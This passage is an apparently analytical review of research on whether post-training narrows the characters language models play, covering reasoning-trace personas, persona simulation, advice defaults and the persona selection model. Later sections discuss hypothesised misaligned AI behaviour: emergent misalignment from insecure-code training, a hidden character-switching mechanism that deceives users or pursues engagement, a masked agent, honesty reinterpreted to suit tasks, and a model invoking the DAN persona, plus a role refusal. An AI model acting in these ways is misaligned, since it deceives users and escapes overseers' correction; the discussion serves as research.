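Kim and colleagues next tried to cause conversational behaviour directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable concept. From 32,768 features in an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, they chose one that responds to words such as "Oh!" and seems to mark surprise or realisation. They added this feature to the model's internal activity, or subtracted it, while the model solved 1,024 Countdown puzzles.

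| Feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the feature increased all four conversational behaviours and added almost six checks of the result to the average trace. The effect was partly specific to conversation. Kim and colleagues tested 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, and the conversational ones improved accuracy by 4.2 points more.

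This is good evidence that the feature affects accuracy, but not that simulated speakers do. In one puzzle, the model has to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it writes a short paragraph and an equation containing 2.5, 1.5 and 3, which are not allowed. When the feature is strengthened, it tries many combinations, often starting with "Wait" or "Another idea", until it finds (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). The longer search could explain the success whether or not it involves several speakers. The review also notes that some other internal process could produce both the dialogue and the accuracy. Weakening the feature reduced all four behaviours but lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, so the unsteered model hardly depended on them.

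Steering also activated a wider range of features that Kim and colleagues classed as related to personality or expertise, but the labels are unreliable. Feature 26139 is labelled as phrases about social interaction in their list of personality features, and as mathematical concepts about integers in their list of expertise features. Feature 14476 is labelled both as emotional themes in stories and as quantities with their units. The mathematical labels are more plausible for arithmetic puzzles.

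### Did reinforcement learning create the voices?

Comparing the released models can't settle this, because neither V3 nor Qwen2.5 is a base model. Instruction tuning may have taught them to write tidy explanations instead of the exchanges their base models would have produced.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 had also learned a conversational style before its main reinforcement learning, from traces that annotators had rewritten in the first person. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a model trained this way then wrote about 600,000 reasoning examples, which the developers used to fine-tune a fresh copy of V3's base model. Kim and colleagues tested a later version of R1, which may have inherited the style.

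Their own training experiment is better evidence. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on Countdown for 250 steps. Correct answers earned 90% of the reward and correct formatting earned 10%. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions with answers and conflicts of perspective became more common throughout training, although nothing rewarded them directly. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model needed fewer changes of approach. Reconciliation hardly increased.

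Dialogue-like text clearly becomes more common, but the evidence for separate speakers is weak. In a trace from step 120, the model tries to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. The judge assigned the attempted sums to one persona and remarks such as "Again, no luck" to another, but the second persona added no new method. The eight attempts include only four different calculations, because several reorder the same additions and subtractions. The model then suggests that the puzzle may be impossible, although 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) equals 14.

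The use of "we" in this trace may be a matter of style, although Kim and colleagues also interpret it as a sign that the personas recognise themselves as a group. People often write "we" when they do mathematics alone, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 used "I" more often.

### Does learning from dialogue help?

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned small models before reinforcement learning, either on conversations between two to four named personas or on monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 38% of puzzles when fine-tuned on conversations and 28% when fine-tuned on monologues. The two versions later reached almost the same accuracy. The gap was larger and lasted longer with Llama-3.2-3B. After 150 steps, the conversation version solved about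 40% of puzzles and the monologue version 18%.

The conversations differ from the monologues in more than the number of speakers. In one printed example, one speaker wrongly rejects the factors 2 and 7, and the other corrects the mistake. The monologue on the same problem accepts both factors immediately. The conversations may therefore have helped by showing how to notice and repair errors. Monologues containing the same errors and corrections would be a fairer comparison.

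Models fine-tuned on Countdown conversations also improved faster than models with no fine-tuning when Kim and colleagues trained both to detect political misinformation. But the test didn't include models fine-tuned on other kinds of worked examples, so it can't show that conversations work better.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million traces from hundreds of training checkpoints and found that shifts in reasoning strategy were rare, did not become more frequent with training and seldom improved accuracy. Kim and colleagues counted any move to a different idea or assumption, which may partly explain why the results differ. But when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro artificially triggered a shift while the model was uncertain, accuracy reliably improved. This fits the steering experiment and suggests that prompting a model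 to reconsider can help even if its spontaneous changes of approach usually don't.

### Are there separate roles inside the network?

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues looked for roles in the model's internal activity instead of only in its text in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026). They defined eight roles, including an interpreter who reads the problem, an explorer who tests ideas, a verifier, and an arbiter who commits to an answer. For each role, they compared the model's activity under a prompt such as "Respond like a strategic planner" with its activity under a prompt discouraging that behaviour. The difference gave a direction they could track while the model answered multiple-choice questions.

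These directions corresponded only weakly to roles in the text. A language model labelled each paragraph with a role, and the researchers checked how highly the internal measurements ranked that role. The measurements did better than a fixed ranking of roles by frequency in only two of the four models. The directions for the eight roles also overlapped so much that they behaved like about two to four independent directions. Measurements along them helped predict whether an answer was correct, but measurements along random directions worked about as well.

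Steering by role also had mixed results, raising the accuracy of three models by 0.8 to 4.4 points but cutting that of Phi-4-reasoning from 53.0% to 38.5%. Herrmann and colleagues do not interpret the roles as separate agents.

The review of Kim and colleagues' study lists three explanations that still fit the evidence. A model may have learned that certain conversational phrases help it reason, it may represent several reasoners internally, or it may combine competing hypotheses in a way that happens to look like a conversation. Only the second would clearly involve several characters. We can't tell which is right from the text alone, because a chain of thought may not accurately record the model's computation. In NYU Tandon's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pavel Izmailov, a researcher there who also works with Anthropic's reasoning team, doubts that current training gives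 models an incentive to write faithful chains of thought.

### More voices in each trace, less difference between traces

Even if the voices are real characters, a model can use more of them in each trace while its traces become more alike. Suppose every passage belongs to a solver, a checker or a doubter. Before training, one voice writes each whole trace, and the three voices are equally common. After training, each voice writes a third of the passages in every trace. Mutual information, the pooled entropy minus the entropy within a trace, again measures how much the traces differ.

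| | Entropy of voices within a trace | Entropy of voices pooled over all traces | Difference between traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | ln 3 = 1.10 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| After training | ln 3 = 1.10 | ln 3 = 1.10 | 0 |

The number of voices per trace has tripled, but every trace now has the same set of voices. Kim and colleagues measured variety within traces. They had only one trace per model for each problem, so they couldn't measure how much a model's repeated attempts at the same problem differ.

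Reinforcement learning could plausibly add changes of voice to a chain of thought while lowering its token entropy. If a routine of proposing an answer, doubting it and then checking it succeeds on most problems, training makes the whole routine more likely, just as it made one solution format dominant in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The model may then be almost certain to write "Wait" after its first answer, so the changes of voice in its trace would be predictable.

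Herrmann and colleagues found signs of such a script. In the reasoning models' text, the interpreter dominated the opening, the explorer and solver the middle, and the arbiter the end. However, these are averages over many traces, and almost any solution begins with the question and ends with an answer. The middle is more informative because the explorer was almost absent there in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the only model in the study not trained for reasoning. The reasoning models' traces thus contained an extra role, but it tended to appear at the same stage.

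## How well do trained models still play different characters?

Trained models can still play many characters when prompted to, but those characters are less varied than real people and often exaggerated. If a prompt doesn't ask for a particular character, the model plays its default, usually a supportive assistant. Training can make this default more dominant without making any other character unavailable, so researchers need to test the default separately from the range of characters that prompts can bring out.

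### Simulating a population

*The Chameleon's Limit* tests how well models play characters they are asked to play. The researchers wrote profiles of 1,144 fictional people, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, occupation, political views and personality traits. Eight models each played all of these people, answering a 44-question personality test, judging 131 moral dilemmas and writing self-introductions. The researchers compared the models' personality test answers with those of 2,058 real people in the United States.

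We can treat each person's 44 answers as a point in space, with people who answer alike close together. Three measures then describe how well the simulated people fill the region that real people occupy:

- **Coverage** is the share of real people who have a simulated person nearby. "Nearby" means within a sphere just large enough to reach a set number of that person's closest human neighbours.
- **Uniformity** shows whether the simulated people form clumps. It is about 0.5 if they are scattered at random and approaches 1 if they are tightly clustered, so a higher value means a less even spread.
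- **Complexity** estimates in how many independent ways similar people's answers differ. If a single trait determined every answer, the points would lie along a line and Complexity would be about 1.

Coverage alone can be a misleading measure of variety. In one illustration, points along a single line came close to 89% of the real people, even though the points varied in only one way.

The researchers used these measures to compare three models along one line of training. The first is Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose chat model. The second had extra supervised fine-tuning on playing characters, and the third, HER-32B, had both this kind of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The final column shows how many of the five possible answers the simulated people effectively used.

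| | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity | Answers in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 |
| With role-play fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 2.35 |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.58 |

Fine-tuning narrowed the population of simulated people on every measure. Reinforcement learning then made the population less clumped and more complex, and spread its answers over the scale almost as widely as real people's. But Coverage fell again, so the simulated people became more different from one another but less like real people.

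The self-introductions became more varied after reinforcement learning, but the characters did not become more distinct. Complexity rose from 19.5 to 25.5, while differences between characters accounted for only 22% of the variation in style, compared with 23% before.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the middle model themselves to approximate an intermediate stage of HER-32B, so differences in fine-tuning may explain part of the last change.

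The narrowing also depended on the task. A Llama model fine-tuned on literary characters gave the neutral answer to 84% of the personality questions, but gave a wider range of answers to the moral dilemmas than any other model. Its narrow personality scores therefore don't show that it had completely lost the ability to play different characters.

Even a model that played every profile perfectly might not have reached full Coverage, because the profiles were sampled combinations of attributes and did not match the people in the comparison group. But when Qwen3-32B played the 2,058 real people from their own profiles, its answers still fell into separate clusters.

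All eight models had already been through post-training, so the study can't show how much variety post-training removed. The researchers left out base models because these don't reliably follow an instruction to play a described person, so a low score could reflect a failure to follow the instruction instead of a lack of characters. The study does show that extra training for role-play did not bring the simulated population closer to the human one.

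### How faithful role-play becomes caricature

A model can follow its instructions closely and still produce unrealistic people. The researchers measured fidelity as the rank correlation between a trait's level in the profile (low, neutral or high) and the score on the personality test. A model therefore does well on this measure if its extraverts score higher on extraversion than its introverts, even if the gap is unrealistically large.

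Suppose one model's extraverts score an average of 3.8 out of 5 and its introverts 2.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each group. The gap is two standard deviations, and a few introverts outscore some of the extraverts, as happens among real people. Another model's groups average 4.7 and 1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each. The gap is 13.6 standard deviations and the groups never overlap. Fidelity is higher for the second model, as mutual information between character and answer would be, although its characters are less believable.

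All the models with fidelity above 0.9 had average gaps of more than 6 standard deviations, and Qwen3-32B's was 13.7. The paper compares this with typical differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between groups of people. That comparison is too harsh, because those groups weren't chosen for having high or low levels of the trait. If a trait follows a normal distribution, the top and bottom thirds of the population differ by about 4.1 standard deviations, but the most faithful models still exaggerated the difference well beyond that.

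A model that ignores the profile does no better. MiniMax-M2-Her, a commercial role-play model, had a fidelity of only 0.41 and small gaps between groups. Its personality answers were more complex than people's, but its Coverage was just 0.06.

Models also leave out some of a character's attributes. On average, 89% of self-introductions mentioned the character's gender and 86% the country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. The researchers searched for keywords, so they would have missed social class when a character conveyed it through a job or a neighbourhood.

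### A supportive default

The default character is easiest to see when a request lets the model decide how to respond. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compares the top-rated human replies to 1,280 personal problems from Reddit with replies from three leading models of late 2025.

A language model scored every reply on how comforting or challenging it was, and on how much it helped the reader face reality and make an informed choice. Replies were grouped into five personas based on these scores. The Healer is supportive, the Stoic challenges constructively, and the Technician gives neutral, practical help. The Enabler comforts people without helping them face their situation, and the Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward. A persona here describes the approach of a single reply, so it is narrower than a character with stable traits.

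The main judge classified over 90% of each model's replies as Healer, compared with 46% of human replies. Two other judges gave lower figures.

| Healer replies, according to | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human reply | 46% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 79% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 63% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 55% | 65% |

All three judges found that the models favoured the Healer far more than people did. They disagreed about whether the models used almost nothing else.

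The same study tested Olmo 3 after each stage of training. According to the main judge, Healer replies rose from 27% in the base model to 70% after supervised fine-tuning and 78% after DPO, then fell to 74% after reinforcement learning. Most of the shift therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, as did most of the loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues measured in Olmo 3. According to the other two judges, Healer replies also became more common after training, but the overall mix of personas became slightly more varied.

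The base model's mix of personas was hardly better suited to the situations. Agreement with the persona of the human reply was 0.07 before post-training and 0.08 afterwards, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The base model varied its approach more by the main judge's measure, but it didn't limit its challenges to the people human advisers would have challenged.

### What prompting can bring back

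Kumar and colleagues tested other prompts only on smaller open models, so their results don't show which approaches the three leading models could take on request. Asking a model to plan its approach before replying made the default Healer replies more common, raising their share from 72% to 84% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 80% to 83% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

Describing the approach of the human reply worked better, lowering those shares to 66% and 61% and raising agreement with the human persona from below 0.1 to about 0.28. These models could therefore vary their approach but needed to be told which one to take, which a person asking for advice usually can't do.

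Some approaches remained hard to elicit even with this help. In 29 situations, the human reply was Stoic. Given six attempts, Olmo 3 Instruct produced at least one Stoic reply in 15% of these situations with an ordinary prompt and in 32% with a description of the approach. Given 64 attempts, it did so in 38% and 59%. With the description, the model could thus offer constructive challenge in most of these situations, though often only after many attempts.

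The sample is small, and the result depends on a judge that is unreliable on the dimension that matters most here, the one that separates a Stoic from a Doomer. The judge's score on that dimension exactly matched a researcher's for only 47% of replies, although it was usually within one step.

The model's internal activity also contained information about which approach the human adviser had taken. Using this activity from before Olmo 3 Instruct began its reply, a simple classifier could identify 75% of the situations that called for a Stoic, but the model gave a Stoic reply in only 5% of them. This is weak evidence that the model recognised when to challenge someone, because a classifier that used only the representations of the input words was nearly as accurate across all approaches (60% compared with 65%).

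A character that a model adopts on request may also fade. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested seven models in long conversations and found that they played their characters less faithfully as the conversations went on, reverting towards their default behaviour. A short personality test can therefore overstate how well a model will keep up a role.

Some models refuse certain roles. HER-32B sometimes declined to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing a policy against stereotypes. Such a refusal prevents the user from getting the character, but it doesn't show that the model can't simulate it.

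### Groups of people who disagree

A model may also need to represent a whole group instead of one member. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of survey and experimental data to test how well 45 models predict the distribution of a population's answers. A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every option equal probability scores about 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

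Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, but the benefit shrank steadily as opinion became more divided. It disappeared at about 80% of the maximum possible entropy, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a question with two options. When opinion was more evenly divided than that, the base models did better.

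Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning directly added 6.5 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, and took away 1.7 points by lowering the entropy of their predictions. Tuning helped overall but made the models worse at representing the most divided groups.

The base models' advantage may come partly from vague predictions. The best of them scored only 15.9, so their predictions were often not much better than giving every option equal probability. On a question that divides people evenly, such a prediction is nearly right even if the model has learned nothing about them.

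Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from their token probabilities, but asked the tuned models to state percentages. The tuned models did much better when they stated percentages than when judged by their own token probabilities. Jang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o could describe a distribution but not sample from it. *SimBench* therefore shows that tuned models still know something about how people disagree, but not that they would reproduce the disagreement if they played those people one at a time.

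Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which they describe as seeking a single mode. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute that reverse KL generally behaves this way. The comparison also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of the other stages of tuning.

The Centaur models are Llama models fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, but it kept the base model's strength on divisive questions. Both fine-tuned versions did better than the base model overall.

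Naming a group in the prompt, instead of the general population, usually made predictions worse. On questions chosen because groups differed strongly, five leading models lost between 1.3 and 4.6 points. The loss was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and smallest for gender (1.2). On questions about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, even the best models often did worse than a prediction that split answers evenly. This may be because people with these traits differ so much from the default assistant, but there is no comparison with base models to confirm it.

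### Rewarding a model for staying in character

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning can teach role-play well, which suggests that it doesn't narrow characters under every reward. They started from a common failure of simulated users. A model playing a depressed patient, for example, often becomes cheerful after a few turns of counselling.

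In one study, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO to play chat partners, students with particular learning styles, and patients. Another language model checked each line against the character's description, and lines that matched earned a reward. Consistency rose by 58.5% for chat partners, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients, and it stayed high in longer conversations. PPO also beat supervised fine-tuning on all three tasks.

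According to the paper's abstract, inconsistency fell by over 55%, which is different from a 55% rise in consistency. For example, if the share of consistent lines rises from 62% to 98%, consistency increases by 58% but inconsistency falls by 95%.

Training and the main test used the same measure, so some of the gain could come from learning what the judge accepts. Human ratings of ten conversations also showed an improvement, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

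Consistency is also only part of playing a character well. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward treats identity as fixed and may penalise people who change their minds for good reason. A patient who mentions the same symptom in every line could get a perfect score, so the reward might encourage caricature. It also doesn't measure whether two patients differ in ways their descriptions don't specify.

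### Does reinforcement learning narrow characters or strengthen what it rewards?

The results on role-play and advice fit the view that reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of a model's existing behaviors earn reward. Rewarding supportive answers would strengthen a supportive default, while rewarding a model for staying in character made it better at playing people unlike that default.

Kumar and colleagues tested this more directly by applying the same reward to models with different starting habits. A language model supplied the reward by rating the quality of advice without seeing the human reply. They trained one copy of Olmo 3 Instruct directly with GRPO, and another after fine-tuning it on its own replies that came closest to the human approach. They then measured how often each model challenged people when a judge thought it was warranted.

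The model did so in 29% of cases with reinforcement learning alone, 40% with fine-tuning alone, and 51% with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning also raised agreement with the human approach from 33% to 41%, measured after unconstructive human approaches were replaced with constructive ones. Reinforcement learning thus made the model's approach more responsive to the situation, especially when the model already produced some constructive challenges for the reward to strengthen.

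Kumar and colleagues restored variety by fine-tuning models on the human replies. These models used all five personas about as evenly as people did, but often turned a constructive challenge into a harsh one. In a study with 178 participants, raters preferred these models' advice to the original model's in only about a quarter of comparisons.

The model trained in two stages did better. A second group of 159 raters thought it more likely than the original to help in the long term, placing it higher in 56% of comparisons, but they also thought it slightly more likely to cause harm. The language models used as judges had predicted less harm.

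None of these experiments shows whether strengthening one character weakens others that are absent from training. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente propose that narrow training can damage a model's general ability to play characters. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of models fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples to behave badly in unrelated situations. Costa and Vicente have a model answer a moral questionnaire as many different people, then measure how much the answers vary between characters and how consistent each character's answers are. A stronger default character would not by itself change these results, because every prompt asks for a specific character.

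## Has one policy replaced the base model's characters?

One policy has probably not replaced the base model's characters in the models that researchers have examined. The Assistant is the dominant character in these models, but they can still write as other speakers, and outside a chat they often continue text much as a base model would. There is less evidence about models trained with far more reinforcement learning, where replacement would be most likely.

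### A default, a barrier or a replacement

The consolidation hypothesis is that heavy reinforcement learning leaves a model with one way of acting that no longer depends on simulating characters. To make this testable, we can write the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a mixture over characters $c$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

The first factor is the probability that the model writes as a given character, and the second is the probability that this character would give that answer.

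Consolidation would mean that a mixture of characters no longer explains what the model writes. The same goals and methods would produce the answer whichever character the prompt named, and only surface features such as vocabulary would change. A weaker claim is that the Assistant has become the default, so $p(c \mid x)$ is close to 1 for the Assistant whenever the prompt doesn't specify a speaker. Another weaker claim is that other characters have become harder to elicit, so their probabilities stay low even when the prompt specifies them.

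Suppose a model can write as a novice or as the Assistant, and a prompt favours the novice by 50 to 1. If the novice starts with a probability of 10%, the prompt raises it to 85%. If training has cut the starting probability to 0.01%, the same prompt raises it only to 0.5%, but a prompt that favours the novice by 100,000 to 1 still raises it to 91%. If training had instead consolidated the characters into one policy, no prompt would bring back the novice, though a prompt could still make the model imitate a novice's wording.

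The hypothesis also needs a limit on what counts as a character. If any pattern of behaviour counts, a consolidated policy is a new character with a probability of 1, and no experiment could refute the claim that the model plays characters. A more useful definition covers only speakers like those in the pretraining text, including fictional AIs. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) is stricter still. It reserves "persona" for a stable profile that we could recognise again, and suggests that many of the characters a model plays may not qualify.

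### Where the worry began

The worry goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which janus published in 2022. It compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. When janus asked "are bugs real?", davinci's answers varied widely, while text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there is no one answer and often gave individual tokens a probability above 99%.

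The model was as rigid in a mock forum story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot as it was on controversial questions. The narrator kept leaving just as the story got going. The story was probably unlike anything in the model's instruction training, so a learned stock reply to controversial questions may not explain the rigidity.

Lower temperature could not explain this. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it departed from the usual template. When janus changed some words partway through an answer, the model adapted to the change and then often returned to the same ending, sometimes word for word. janus called these endings attractors and found none in the base model, even at low temperatures. In these cases text-davinci-002 seemed to janus more like an agent pursuing a goal than a simulator, though janus did not yet know what the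 resemblance meant.

Changing the prompt could recover some of the missing variety. Text-davinci-002 strongly favoured certain "random" numbers, such as 97, but spread its choices fairly evenly when the prompt imitated a Python session. These results suggest that training made the base model's characters harder to reach rather than replacing them.

The original title wrongly attributed the collapse to RLHF. janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after learning that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by another method. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that this method was fine-tuning on highly rated samples. It also found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, some of which had higher entropy than base models in certain cases.

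The observations are still valid, but they are not evidence about reinforcement learning. They fit the Olmo 3 results, in which supervised fine-tuning removed most of the variety. janus does cite one case that involved reinforcement learning, an OpenAI summariser trained too hard against its reward model. It wrote every summary in a single template, with recurring misspellings such as "postponees".

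### Training examples as evidence about a character

The persona selection model is the most developed account of how characters could survive post-training. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Training a model to give a certain answer strengthens the traits of characters who would give it.

This could explain why fine-tuning on code with security flaws the user didn't ask for can make a model say it wants to harm people. Someone who slips flaws into code is more likely to be malicious. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, the same code is no longer a sign of malice, and the model doesn't become broadly harmful. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century.

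One critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a model that stayed well-meaning would also have seemed to confirm the theory. The reply was that the theory predicts only that training makes malice more common, and that the flaws in the training examples looked unusually deliberate. The critic agreed that the result with bird names was harder to dismiss. Predictions made before such experiments would be more convincing than later explanations.

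Measurements inside the network also suggest that training reuses the base model's characters. In GPT-4o, researchers found a feature that strongly controls this kind of broad misbehaviour and also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Other researchers found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotions are as easy to detect in the internal activity of base models as in instruction-tuned models, although training rearranges how the network represents them.

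Post-training adds some new features, often related to refusals or the chat format, but they made up less than 1% of the total in one comparison. Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may find reused features more easily than new ones. Reused features are also only indirect evidence of reused characters, because a consolidated policy could keep the base model's concept of sarcasm without simulating a sarcastic character.

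### What could lie behind the Assistant

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the network could influence what it does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities.

The operating system view is at one end of the spectrum. In this view, the network is still a simulator without goals, as in janus's *Simulators*. Post-training may add simple mechanisms, such as a filter for sexual content, but it doesn't create any agent other than the Assistant.

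In the router view, post-training creates a mechanism that picks characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a well-informed character who lies. It could also learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020, but only for that topic. This second character would be honest in denying it, but the system as a whole would still deceive the user. A router could also pursue a goal that none of its characters has, such as keeping users engaged, by switching characters whenever a user seems bored.

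The shoggoth view is at the other end, and is named after an alien creature that wears a friendly mask in a popular drawing. On this view, the network itself is an agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might stop in unusual circumstances. Marks and colleagues also consider human-like actors who play the Assistant, and stories whose plot leads the Assistant astray.

Consolidation is closest to the shoggoth view, in which a hidden agent plays the characters, but it goes further by claiming that one policy has replaced them. A hidden agent could keep the full range of characters and play any of them well, so successful role-play is evidence against consolidation but not against a hidden agent.

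### Why training might keep using characters

Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect reuse. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities the base model already has. For example, a base model can write good code but often writes poor code because poor code is common in its training text. The evidence is mixed. One study found that models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, while another found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

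The second reason is that post-training aims to make the model behave like a helpful, knowledgeable person in conversation, and it is easier to do this by adapting characters the base model can already simulate than by building a new agent. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into the limbs of very different animals.

Both reasons depend on the amount and kind of training. Networks that start from random weights can learn superhuman Go by reinforcement learning alone, so an agent can arise without characters. Marks and colleagues concede that a massive increase in post-training would give a model more opportunity to develop its own goals. Characters may also be less useful for tasks unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data.

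On the other hand, post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they did not notice the persona selection model becoming a worse guide to behaviour, though this is only an impression. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* likewise expresses confidence that characters are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confidence that they explain everything or will remain a good explanation.

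### What trained models write outside the Assistant's turn

If one policy had replaced the base model's characters, the same goals and habits should appear in every kind of text, but in ordinary cases they don't. For example, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting. The model treated the request as part of a data file and continued with the settings of a Python notebook instead of writing a poem.

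This can even happen in a chat. When a user's whole message was the placeholder "{prompt}", Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a computer program, apparently because such placeholders usually appear in code. It could still continue arbitrary documents after being trained as an assistant.

Other results show that the Assistant's traits do spread to other characters. In one test, the user's message says that a coin toss will decide whether the task is a simple probability problem (heads) or a plan for poisoning a city's water (tails). The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

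Marks and colleagues tried 50 versions of a coin flip, pairing each of five tasks that the model favoured with each of five that it disfavoured and swapping which side of the coin led to which task. The trained model gave much higher probabilities to the outcomes that led to favoured tasks, while its base model usually gave about even odds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject every time it had to continue a plain document about making a biological weapon.

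So the trained model is no longer a neutral predictor of text. The coin-flip result could mean that the network has preferences of its own, as in the shoggoth view. It could also mean that the network has learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or that the Assistant's traits have spread to other speakers, much as mentions of goblins spread from ChatGPT's Nerdy personality to its other replies.

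The coin-flip test is also closer to ordinary chat than it may seem, because the model was still writing within a chat, although it wrote the user's words instead of the Assistant's. The test shows that training changed how the model writes the user as well as the Assistant, but it doesn't show that all speakers have merged.

### Does strong reinforcement learning leave characters behind?

Some critics accept that weak reinforcement learning selects among the model's characters, but expect strong reinforcement learning to produce behaviour that fits none of them. A little training mainly makes some of the model's existing behaviour more common, which looks like choosing a more helpful speaker, but much more training strengthens whatever earns reward, whether or not any person would do it. As evidence, these critics cite chains of thought that become harder for people to read, since choosing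 among human-like speakers should leave the reasoning human-like. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the unreadable reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 came largely from one company's faulty setup.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes how reasoning might become independent of character. A model can propose an answer, write "wait", propose another and choose the best. This loop needs no character, and character affects only which answers the model proposes and which it chooses. For example, a kind robot making coffee would not think of kicking a baby out of its way, or would reject the idea if it did. Reinforcement learning improves both proposing and choosing, and eventually the model may need concepts that no character in its pretraining text had.

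The essay treats the persona selection model as roughly true, but raises the concern that pretraining text contains no real superintelligence. A model trained to that level would have to extrapolate how a superintelligent Assistant behaves, and might do so badly. One reply is that traits strengthened throughout training should persist, since nothing resets them when the model passes some threshold of ability. Another is that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either. Both replies address whether the Assistant would keep good values, but neither shows that a heavily trained model would still be simulating a character.

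Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, expects the Assistant to become distorted rather than replaced. A model trained to be honest might reinterpret honesty so that it no longer interferes with its tasks. It might also start to pursue for their own sake things it first pursued as means, such as gathering information or impressing people. Kokotajlo agreed with a summary that compared the result to a forelimb after long evolution. It would still descend from the Assistant but look less and less like any character in the pretraining text.

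This would eventually produce a way of acting that matches no known character, which is the first half of the consolidation hypothesis. The second half would not necessarily follow, because the Assistant could change beyond recognition while the model kept the ability to write as a novice or a villain.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can act through characters. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) cites an experiment that rewarded a reasoning model for giving incorrect advice. After this training, the model named characters such as DAN, a well-known rule-breaking persona, more often in its chains of thought. Naming a character doesn't prove that the character causes the behaviour, so the paper recommends intervening on the character directly. If researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of DAN and the bad advice continued,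 something else would have to be responsible.

The Assistant might also gain a special status without very strong reinforcement learning. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* argues that the Assistant differs from other roles because it works as a model of the system itself. The users, Python interpreters and memory files that a model encounters fit the Assistant role, whereas a model that identifies as John F. Kennedy soon meets contradictions, such as its own fluency in most common human and programming languages. This could explain why the Assistant is a stable default, but it gives no reason to expect the other characters to disappear.

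### What each view predicts

The table sets out what each view most naturally implies for four tests.

| Test | Simulator without goals | Mechanism that picks characters | Agent behind a mask | Consolidated policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt asks for another character | The character appears if the prompt is strong enough | The same, unless rewards taught the mechanism to avoid that character | A good performance, unless it conflicts with the agent's goals | The right vocabulary, with the same goals and methods as always |
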